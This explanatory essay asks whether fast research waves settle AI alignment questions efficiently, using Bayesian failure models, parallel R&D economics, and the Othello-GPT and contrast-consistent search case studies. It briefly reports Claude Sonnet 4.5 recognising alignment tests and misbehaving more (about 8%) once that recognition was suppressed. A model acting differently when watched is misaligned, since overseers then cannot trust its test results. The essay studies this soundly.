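# Whether fast research waves resolve alignment questions efficiently

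## What is a research wave, and what would count as resolving a question efficiently?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". The definition focuses on behaviour because scientists still know little about what goals, if any, today's systems have.

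Alignment research often comes in waves. A research wave is a period, usually of months to two years, in which the number of people and papers on one method or finding rises fast and then falls. A wave may be a quick or a wasteful way to find out whether a method works.

### The phases of a wave

A research wave starts with a first claim, a result that looks important and that other people can build on. Follow-up studies then appear in a rush. Some repeat the result, some apply the method to new models or tasks, and some challenge the result. These studies may lead to a verdict, a conclusion shared by most informed researchers about whether the method works for a stated purpose or whether the claim is true. If they don't, the open points stay unresolved. Either way, the researchers move on to other topics.

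Others divide the sequence differently. *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) describes one scheme with four stages (birth, growth, maturity, senility) and another with five, and there is no agreed number. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) heard a similar story from 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. The interviewees said that after a key paper, people rush to apply the new method to every available task, which one of them called "picking the low-hanging fruit". When the easy applications run out, work on the method's flaws becomes more common, and often a new breakthrough starts the cycle again.

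Publication counts show the same fast rise that those recollections describe. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sorted 80,814 papers from five large AI conferences by topic. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 757 in 2023 and 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) grew steadily over the same period, so not every topic in a growing field surges.

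The decline of a wave is harder to measure than its rise. Research on diffusion models was still growing when Khanbayov and Kurban's data ended. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13,388 papers from a feed in which users of the website Hugging Face vote for notable work. The median topic took eight months to reach its largest share of the papers and one month to lose half of that share. The one-month figure probably overstates how fast topics decline, because a topic needed only 15 papers to be included, and a topic that small will often peak by chance in one month and return to normal the next. A topic's share can also shrink while its paper count grows, as happened with large language models.

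### Why alignment is prone to waves

Experiments in alignment are quick. A biologist may need years for a publishable result, whereas someone with an existing language model and a new idea can often try it out in days. The team behind Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* aims to give an open-ended exploration two weeks before it looks for a hard test of whatever turned up. (Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network.)

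Researchers also share results quickly, by posting them as preprints or on forums instead of waiting for journals. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, counted fewer than 20 alignment articles a year on the main forum and the main preprint server in 2017 and more than 400 by 2022. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn of the research group Apollo Research complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and compared three months at the frontier to three years elsewhere.

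The community is also small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 600 full-time technical researchers, though one reader argued from past revisions that the true figure could be 50 to 100% higher. If the lower figure is right, a hundred researchers changing topic would be a sixth of the field. Across the 6,442 papers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), over 80% of collaborations were within either the safety community or the ethics community.

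### Five technical terms

Several well-documented waves concern interpretability, and a handful of terms is enough to follow them.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers can record all of them without knowing what any single one means.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

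$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Here the $x$'s are the activations, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labelled examples. If the score $s$ passes a threshold, the probe raises a flag. A bank scores loan applicants in a similar way, adding points for income, subtracting points for missed payments and refusing a loan below a cut-off. The model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra computation.

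A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train it to use few items while still reconstructing the original activations closely, in the hope that each item will be a concept people can understand. Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't need labelled examples of the thing it should detect. SAEs set off their own wave, with enthusiasm in 2023 and disappointment by 2024–2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*.

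A baseline is a simpler or older method that a new method must beat to be worth using. For a weather forecaster, it is the guess that tomorrow will be like today. Baselines can be deliberately crude. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed parts of an SAE at random values and found that these versions matched fully trained ones on interpretability.

An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ in kind from the training data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built one for probes that detect harmful requests. The training data included four jailbreaks, which are wordings that trick a model into helping. The test used two other jailbreaks, along with requests from different datasets. Plain linear probes did almost perfectly on this test, and probes that read only a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did clearly worse.

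### Three kinds of question

"Does it work?" can mean at least three things in the middle of a wave, and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Sometimes the question is whether a reported finding is true. Other researchers can repeat the experiment, change the model or the data, and see whether the effect survives. It may well survive only in part. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four families of models and then applied them to later models derived from the originals. The probes kept about the same accuracy, so the finding that they transfer held. The paper also tested whether the probes detect anything beyond alarming words. They clearly did on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of the advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the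 probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

A different question is whether a method beats the alternatives at a stated task. Answering it requires a baseline that someone has tried hard to make work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes for detecting cyberattack requests with the obvious alternative of asking another language model to judge each prompt. The best probes, which are more complex than linear ones, did about as well as the language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since put probes of this kind into its Gemini models. Comparison can also show that a method is less useful than it seemed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines tasks where SAEs had seemed promising, such as finding faulty data, and reports similar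 results from simple methods that use no SAE.

Experiments on today's models can answer both of those questions. They can't directly answer whether an approach will help with future, more capable systems, because those systems don't exist yet. Researchers instead use proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. Google DeepMind's example is Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour on a set of alignment tests, in large part because it could tell that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's activations to suppress that recognition, its misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. The long-term goal is to stop much more capable models from acting differently when tested, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best stand-ins available for those models.

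How much a proxy task shows depends on how well it tracks the goal. The DeepMind team's rule is to ask whether success on the task would make you believe you were closer to the goal. A lie detector that catches a model only when it writes down its plan to lie could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives more carefully. So a wave can reach a sound conclusion about a task but make little progress on the question about future systems.

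### Four measures of efficiency

Researchers resolve a question when they reach a verdict on it. How efficiently a wave does this depends on how long the verdict took, how much researcher time it used, how likely it is to be wrong, and what other work was left undone meanwhile.

Time to a verdict runs from the publication of the first claim until most informed researchers share a conclusion. The start is easy to date, but the end usually isn't, because there is no formal record of when researchers came to agree. A wave that drifts without reaching a shared conclusion has no end date.

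Researcher-time is the total work of everyone involved, including people whose results duplicated someone else's or were never published. It can rise as calendar time falls. Suppose a hundred people settle a question in six months, and ten people could have settled it in three years. The larger group finishes two and a half years sooner but uses 50 researcher-years instead of 30. In a field of 600 people, 50 researcher-years is a twelfth of the researcher-time available in a year. Whether the earlier answer is worth the extra 20 researcher-years depends on how urgent it is.

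A verdict can be wrong in two ways, with different consequences. Researchers may accept a method that fails, and developers may then rely on it. Or they may drop a method that would have worked with more effort, and the mistake can go unnoticed because nobody is studying the method any more. A verdict should also specify the purpose it applies to. The DeepMind team came to think SAEs were a poor choice when researchers already know what they are looking for, but useful for finding things nobody expected. On that view, "SAEs don't work" is close to right for the first purpose but wrong for the second.

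The work left undone is the hardest to measure, because we have to guess what people would otherwise have worked on. Topic counts give a hint. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations (the most theoretical part of the field) falls from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and work on interpretability and understanding falls from 55.9% to 32.5%. A falling share is weak evidence of neglect, though, because the field grew a lot in those years and a topic could lose share without losing people. Researchers may also have had good reasons to leave.

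The four measures trade off against one another. A field that stops early saves researcher time and frees people for other topics, but accepts a higher risk of error.

### The case for waves and the case against

People who favour fast waves tend to start from urgency. The DeepMind team thinks very capable AI may be only two to five years away and particularly values work that produces results within that time, which a ten-year programme can't do. It also argues that research makes faster progress per unit of effort when it includes frequent tests. A crowd can run many tests at once, trying a method on dozens of tasks in the time a single group would need for a few. Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees credited the first rush after a key paper with finding the seemingly obvious ideas that don't work. A popular method also attracts people who want to prove it wrong. If they succeed, everyone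 else can stop, and a failed idea takes up a year or so of effort when it might have taken a decade.

The opposing case is that a crowd repeats the easy work many times. Follow-up studies in a rush tend to use the same few models, datasets and metrics, so a flaw in one of these can make them all succeed or fail together. The hard comparisons may come late. Google DeepMind's researchers felt they had learned little either way about the central hope for SAEs in the first six months, when they were mostly improving metrics they did not know how to interpret. Other approaches also lose people. One of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees said that "everybody collapses on this one approach" and "everything else gets abandoned". People can drop a method as hastily as they took it up, and *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blog post by agarriga, calls the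 loss of faith in SAEs an overcorrection. Many people also leave no explanation for the next person who has the same idea. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* said that "most people pivot quietly" and thanked the lead author for writing down the DeepMind team's reasons for changing course.

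## How much should a burst of quick experiments change our minds?

How reliably many quick failures settle a question depends on how good each trial is and how similar the trials are. A small probability model quantifies both.

### Counting failures

Suppose a new method either works for some purpose or doesn't. Before anyone tries it, informed researchers give it a probability $q$ of working, called the prior probability. A team then spends two weeks on a quick trial. If the method works, the team detects this with probability $p$ and otherwise reports a failure, perhaps because it chose a bad setting, stopped training too early or had a bug in its code. Assume for now that a useless method always fails the trial.

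Now $n$ teams try the method independently, and all of them fail. A useless method would produce that record with certainty, and a working one with probability $(1-p)^n$. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

$$P(\text{works} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{q(1-p)^n}{q(1-p)^n + 1 - q}$$

With $q = p = 0.5$, one failure lowers the probability from 50% to 33%, three lower it to 11%, and ten lower it to about 0.1%. On these assumptions, a wave is a very good way to reject a method, since ten teams working at once could do it in two weeks.

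How much a burst of quick experiments should change our minds depends heavily on how good each trial is. Suppose we start out thinking a method has a 50% chance of working. If a quick trial has only a 10% chance of detecting a working method, ten failures lower that probability to 26%. A single failure in a careful trial with an 80% chance of detection would lower it even further, to 17%.

### When every trial has the same flaw

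The formula treats each failure as a fresh piece of luck, which is wrong if the teams share a flawed model, dataset or metric. Let $c$ be the probability that a shared flaw of this kind hides the effect from every team. The chance that a working method fails all $n$ trials is then no longer $(1-p)^n$ but

$$c + (1-c)(1-p)^n$$

With $c = 0.3$, the probability that the method works is 39% after one failure, 28% after three and 23% after ten, and it barely falls after that. By the tenth failure, if the method does work, the trials are almost certainly flawed, and another trial of the same kind can't test for that.

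A trial of a different kind can. Suppose each team uses its own set-up, and each set-up has its own separate 30% chance of hiding the effect:

| Failures in a row | No hidden flaw | One flaw shared by all trials | A separate possible flaw in each trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 39% | 39% |
| 3 | 11% | 28% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 23% | 1% |
| No limit | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Three failures in three different set-ups are stronger evidence than a thousand failures in one. Real set-ups are never completely separate, so the last column is optimistic, but even partial variety helps. Someone who joins a wave late usually contributes more by changing the model or the metric than by repeating the popular experiment.

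The people searching for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, had to deal with a shared flaw. Two ships listened for a month for the beacons on the plane's two flight recorders and heard nothing. French investigators later asked a team of analysts to map where the wreck probably lay, given the earlier failed searches. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the calculation. The team put the chance that a beacon survived the crash at 80%, and the chance of hearing a working beacon within range at 90%. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If the beacons survived or failed together, the chance was only 72%. The team settled on 77%, giving more weight to the lower figure.

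They also doubted the first six days of searching by air and ship, which had found no debris. They judged it 70% likely that this search had been ineffective for some unknown reason, which is the formula above with $c = 0.7$. Because they still distrusted the beacons, they drew a second map that assumed neither had worked. In April 2011, a new search found the wreck after one week, in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. The second map had given that area a high probability. The one beacon that investigators recovered and tested gave no signal even with a full battery. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), a published comment on the paper, points out that searchers who had ruled out that area would not have found the plane.

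Unanimous successes have a similar weakness, and past a certain point, additional ones can count against a claim. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, give the example of a police line-up. A witness picks out a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But one line-up in a hundred is biased, so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few, each additional witness who agrees lowers the probability, because in a fair line-up somebody would probably have disagreed by then. We should likewise suspect that a benchmark is biased if every new method succeeds on it.

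More failures can also raise the probability that a method works, once we drop the assumption that useless methods always fail. Suppose a useless method passes a sound trial 5% of the time by chance, and there is again a 0.3 probability of a shared flaw that makes every trial fail whatever the method. The probability that the method works drops to about 28% after six failures but rises to 40% after thirty, because thirty trials without even one false success suggest that the test can't detect anything.

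### What parallel work costs

How much extra labor many teams use compared with one depends on the kind of work. At one extreme, every hour of searching is equally likely to produce the answer, whoever does it. If one team would need 20 months on average, ten teams working at once would need two. Both use 20 team-months on average, as long as everyone stops when the first team succeeds.

At the opposite extreme, every team must complete the same fixed steps, such as collecting a dataset, training a model and waiting for the results. If the steps take one team 20 months, ten teams also need 20 months, and they use 200 team-months in total.

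Most research combines preparation that each team must do with a search that teams can divide among themselves. If preparation takes three months and the search would take one team 20 months on average, a single team needs 23 months. Ten teams need five months and use 50 team-months, while a hundred teams need 3.2 months and use 320. Going from one team to ten saves 18 months, but adding another ninety saves less than two. If one team publishes its tools early, the others can skip some of the preparation, which makes it easier to justify using more teams.

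In a 1961 paper on research and development, the economist Richard Nelson gave the classic analysis of when parallel effort is worthwhile. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out and extends his example of a new fighter aircraft. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 the design is good, and finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. The air force can pay for one prototype, or pay for several different ones at once and finish the best.

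| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the air force from finishing a bad design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three is best. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

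Scherer objects that Nelson left out the last row of the table, in which the air force tests one design, drops it if it is bad, and only then pays for the next. This is the cheapest and slowest of the four strategies. It saves about $10 million compared with three prototypes at once but takes 19 months longer, so it is the better choice if a month is worth less than about $540,000. Someone who expects very capable AI within a few years will probably value a month at more than that, but someone who expects to have decades may not.

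According to *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), pursuing several alternatives in parallel is most clearly right when the advance sought is large, there is real uncertainty about which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Quick trials of alignment methods often meet all three conditions, including the last, since two weeks of work is short compared with a research programme of several years.

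But the prototypes in Nelson's example are *different designs*. If two teams build the same design, the air force pays $100 million and still waits 58 months, which is worse than paying for a single team. Nelson's argument therefore supports a wave in which people try different methods, or very different versions of one method, but not one in which ten teams run nearly the same experiment.

Scherer's calculations also suggest that research waves are badly timed. In one, each project has a 5% chance of success, and the planner wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts with six projects and builds up to 17 in the last period, because an early success would make the later projects unnecessary. A research wave instead has its rush of projects at the start. This may not matter much, since Scherer found that modest departures from the best schedule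 add little to the cost. Waves also have no one deciding how many teams join, whereas Nelson's air force decides how many prototypes to build. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* finds that uncertainty can justify some duplication between competing firms, but that competition may produce too much of it.

### Dropping the better method too early

So far we have assumed that the number of trials is fixed in advance. In practice, researchers watch each other's results and abandon a method when it looks bad, so early results determine how much evidence anyone collects about it later. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this in 2010.

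Each researcher in the model chooses between two methods, one of which succeeds very slightly more often. In every round, each researcher makes 1,000 attempts with whichever method looks better to them, then revises their estimates using their own results and those of their contacts. If early bad luck makes the better method look worse to everyone, they all drop it, and nobody produces the new results that could correct the mistake.

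In Zollman's simulations, groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results made this mistake most often. Groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, were slower but more often right. Unlucky results spread slowly around the ring, so somebody was usually still using the better method. Zollman argued that groups benefit from transient diversity, meaning that researchers should keep working on different methods for a while but not forever. Stubborn researchers also protected groups from the mistake, even when everyone shared all their results. Groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected did badly, because many of them still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds.

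Alignment researchers share results so quickly that they come close to Zollman's fully connected group, but it is less clear whether they should worry about this. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the simulations with many other settings and found that sharing less helps only in a narrow range of them. Zollman's two methods had success rates about a tenth of a percentage point apart. With ten researchers and rates of 50% and 51%, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points, and it disappeared once the better method's rate reached 52.5%. Larger groups gained little from sharing less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's tiny difference, the fully connected group chose correctly 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group took 20.

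The effect is strongest when there are few researchers, when each collects little data at a time and when the methods are nearly equal. Some alignment topics may meet these conditions, since a new method might have only a few dozen people working on it, each running small trials. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies to hiding results, such as having some researchers keep exploring a method that looks unpromising, or requiring a minimum amount of data before anyone accepts or rejects it. The evidence for transient diversity is stronger, because it was valuable in all the models they discuss. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways to improve a group's solutions work by prolonging this diversity.

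But the reassuring finding for large groups depends on every new result being unbiased and independent. If a hundred researchers share a flawed test, the extra data will only make them more confident in the wrong answer.

Zollman's historical example fits the shared-flaw model better than it fits his own. For decades doctors blamed peptic ulcers mainly on stomach acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found that a bacterium was the major cause. On the usual account, doctors had abandoned the bacterial theory because so many of them read and believed a 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) analysed the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the theory. They doubt that history offers many clear cases of harm from scientists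 sharing results too freely. Palmer had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria, but his staining technique was unsuitable for detecting the kind that mattered, so for this question his large study was worth about as much as a single trial.

### What the models leave out

All of these models simplify the question by treating a method as either working or not working. The failure formula also assumes that teams learn nothing from each other. In a good wave, the tenth team knows what went wrong for the first nine, so its chance of detecting a working method should be higher. The formula also requires the true number of failures, which nobody knows if some teams never report theirs.

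*Research Waves* (Baccara, Levy and Razin, 2024) models researchers with career concerns, who choose once and for all between two fields and whose rewards depend on how promising their field looks later. The pattern of their choices depends on what kind of news the fields produce, and it doesn't require anyone to reason badly about the evidence. If news comes only as refutations, each month without one makes the favoured field look safer. Everyone then joins it, and the other field goes unexplored unless a refutation arrives early. If news comes only as breakthroughs, each month without one makes the favoured field look less promising, and a second surge, into the neglected field, can follow.

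The most serious gap is that nobody knows $q$, $p$ or $c$. Suppose an enthusiast gives a method a 90% chance of working and a sceptic gives it 10%. With $p = 0.5$ and no shared flaw, three failures leave the enthusiast at 53% and the sceptic at 1%, but after ten failures both are below 1% and agree that the method almost certainly doesn't work. With a 30% chance of a shared flaw, they never agree, even though both reason correctly from the same evidence. However many trials of the same kind fail, the enthusiast stays above 72% and the sceptic falls towards 3%.

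Even a better statistical model needs numbers we don't have. In *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, McElreath and Smaldino (2018) analyse a fuller model that includes false positives and unpublished results. When one new hypothesis in ten is true and studies are good, most hypotheses with at least two more positive findings than negative ones are true. When one in a thousand is true and studies are weaker, the lead has to be five or more. They note that there is no consensus on the base rate, the share of new hypotheses that are true, though most scientists they know think their own is better than average. They also find that the same factors make both first findings and replications unreliable.

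$p$ is the easiest of the three unknowns to check. A team can run its quick trial on a case where it already knows the effect exists and see how often the trial detects it. The sonar crews looking for Flight 447 had this kind of check, because they kept finding things as small as oil drums on the seabed. The crews listening for the beacons did not, so they couldn't tell whether silence meant a dead beacon or an empty stretch of sea.

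## Have quick follow-ups corrected mistaken claims about what models represent?

Researchers corrected three prominent claims from 2022 about language models' internals, one after five months, one after eleven months and one after a year. The timing seems to have depended mostly on when somebody thought of the right test.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 grid. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can alter squares on the far side of the board.

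In October 2022, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues) described Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games played with random legal moves. The model was given neither the board nor the rules, yet its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether it represented the state of the board or had learned only statistical patterns in the lists.

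The researchers trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from Othello-GPT's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, compared with 27% to 29% for an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, reduced the error to 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations until a probe's output matched a different board, the model mostly predicted moves that were legal on the new board. They concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

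The non-linear part of this conclusion mattered because much of interpretability relies on the hypothesis that models represent features as directions in their activations, which can be read off with a weighted sum. Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, predicted that the probes were doing extra computation on top of a linear representation, but Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the paper, thought the representation itself was non-linear.

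Neel Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* showed in March 2023 that Olah was right. It reported that a linear probe could read the board almost perfectly if it labelled each disc "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" or "white". Nanda had noticed neurons that responded on every other move. The relative labels are more natural because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the other player moves.

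A little algebra shows why the old labels defeated linear probes. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it doesn't. Let $t$ be $+1$ if black moves next and $-1$ if white does. The disc is black exactly when $mt = +1$. Suppose the activations contain $m$ and $t$, and a linear probe computes

$$s = am + bt + k$$

which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases give $a+b+k$ and $-a-b+k$. These add up to $2k$, so $k$ must be positive. The two white cases give $a-b+k$ and $-a+b+k$, which also add up to $2k$, so $k$ must be negative. No choice of weights works. A non-linear probe can combine $m$ and $t$ by multiplying them, and Nanda suspects that the original probes had learned to do something equivalent.

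Li and colleagues' linear probes failed at all eight layers of two trained models, but all sixteen tests shared a flaw in the choice of labels.

Nanda got his main results in about 20 hours. He warned that some of the finer details were probably wrong, and he had tried editing the model's representation of the board in only a few cases. In September, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reported more systematic tests in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, comparing the probes on 1,000 games. The best linear probe was 75.0% accurate with the old labels and 99.6% accurate with the new ones, slightly better than the non-linear probe's 98.7%. They could also change the model's representation of a square by adding a single direction to its activations. After such an edit, the model's predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12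 for the original, more complicated method and 2.72 with no edit.

The correction strengthened the main claim that Othello-GPT represents the board by showing that the representation was easier to read than its discoverers had thought.

Other researchers then tested how general the finding was. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites 2023 work that found linear board representations even in a single-layer model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, although errors rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Because probes can mislead, Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map that aligned one model's activations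 with another's. They report up to 99% accuracy without giving the method any matched examples, and consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier probes. The result is good evidence that different models learn much the same thing, but weaker evidence that they learn a complete board, since all seven trained on the same two collections of games.

There are better reasons to doubt that the model relies on one coherent picture of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, point out that a high rate of legal moves proves little. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, played until the grid is full, a program that picks columns at random without tracking the board will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The researchers instead tested whether a model treats two sequences of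 moves that reach the same board as equivalent. The Othello model trained on random games did well, but a version trained on real championship games did not. It would predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when they replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones.

Even the model trained on random games doesn't always need to work out the board state before predicting legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board state. They suggested that it uses shortcuts when few squares are empty. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) likewise describes the model as having an internal world model but also using brittle heuristics.

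The most useful recent check is a baseline from *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), which predicts the board from who placed each disc and ignores every change of colour. It got 80% of squares right. The linear black/white probe got only 74%, so it gave no evidence that the model tracks colour changes. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", the linear probe reached 99% and, by Garg's measure, recovered 92% of what the baseline missed.

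It is therefore well established that the model trained on random games represents the board linearly, but less clear how much of its play depends on that representation. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) finds that this model largely follows the rules, though the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., December 2022) proposed a way to extract a model's knowledge from its activations without using any correct answers. A model may output common misconceptions, or whatever people rate highly, even when its activations contain better information. An ordinary probe needs reliable labels, which people can't supply for questions that are too hard for them.

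Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then records the model's activations for each text and subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts, which removes most of the trace of the last word itself. Finally, it trains a linear probe to give the two texts probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, so as to minimise the average over all questions of

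$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for one that gives 0.5 and 0.5. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine which side means "true". The researchers used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy on the test questions.

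CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for prompting the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. The most encouraging result came from prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions. These lowered one model's direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a model are likely to be consistent in the way truth is, so a probe that meets this consistency condition has probably found something close to what the model represents as true.

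Robert Huben raised doubts that same month, suggesting that a model able to play many roles might contain many truth-like features. In March 2023, Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reanalysed the method using a modified version of the original code. Some of the results supported the method. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each, so CCS was finding something the datasets had in common.

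Other results counted against CCS. Probes with random weights averaged 75% on some easy datasets, partly because the scoring swapped "true" and "false" whenever a probe did worse than chance. There was also no single truth direction. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and found more than 20 probes with similar accuracy on most datasets. On new questions, the loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. Many of the probes classified both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false, which the loss was supposed to prevent.

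Burns replied that he agreed with most of this. He wrote that the paper had never claimed to find a unique direction, and that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still removes four-fifths of the errors. In May, Scott Emmons pointed out that the original paper's own results undercut the consistency idea. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most, was 97–98% as effective as CCS when applied to the same pairs of texts.

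The decisive criticism came in December 2023, a year after the first claim. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly. Take a property $h$ that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Let the probe give $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Then

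$$L = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

The terms in the first bracket cancel, and one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always zero. A second theorem shows that one can turn any CCS probe into a probe for an arbitrary property without changing a slightly corrected version of the loss.

These proofs show only that such probes exist. A linear probe might be unable to express most of them, or training might favour truth. The team therefore ran experiments on three language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews. Unsupervised methods that had previously distinguished positive reviews from negative ones now did no better than chance. PCA separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. CCS probes that differed only in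 their random starting weights could find different features.

More realistic distractions had similar effects. When the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of each review, the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt said only that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on company questions, while the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right ones. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may not be tracking Alice's beliefs. Where the prompt states her opinion, a probe might just detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. Either way, the probe isn't detecting the model's knowledge. Ordinary probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the right information was in the activations, and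 the unsupervised methods were picking out whatever was most prominent.

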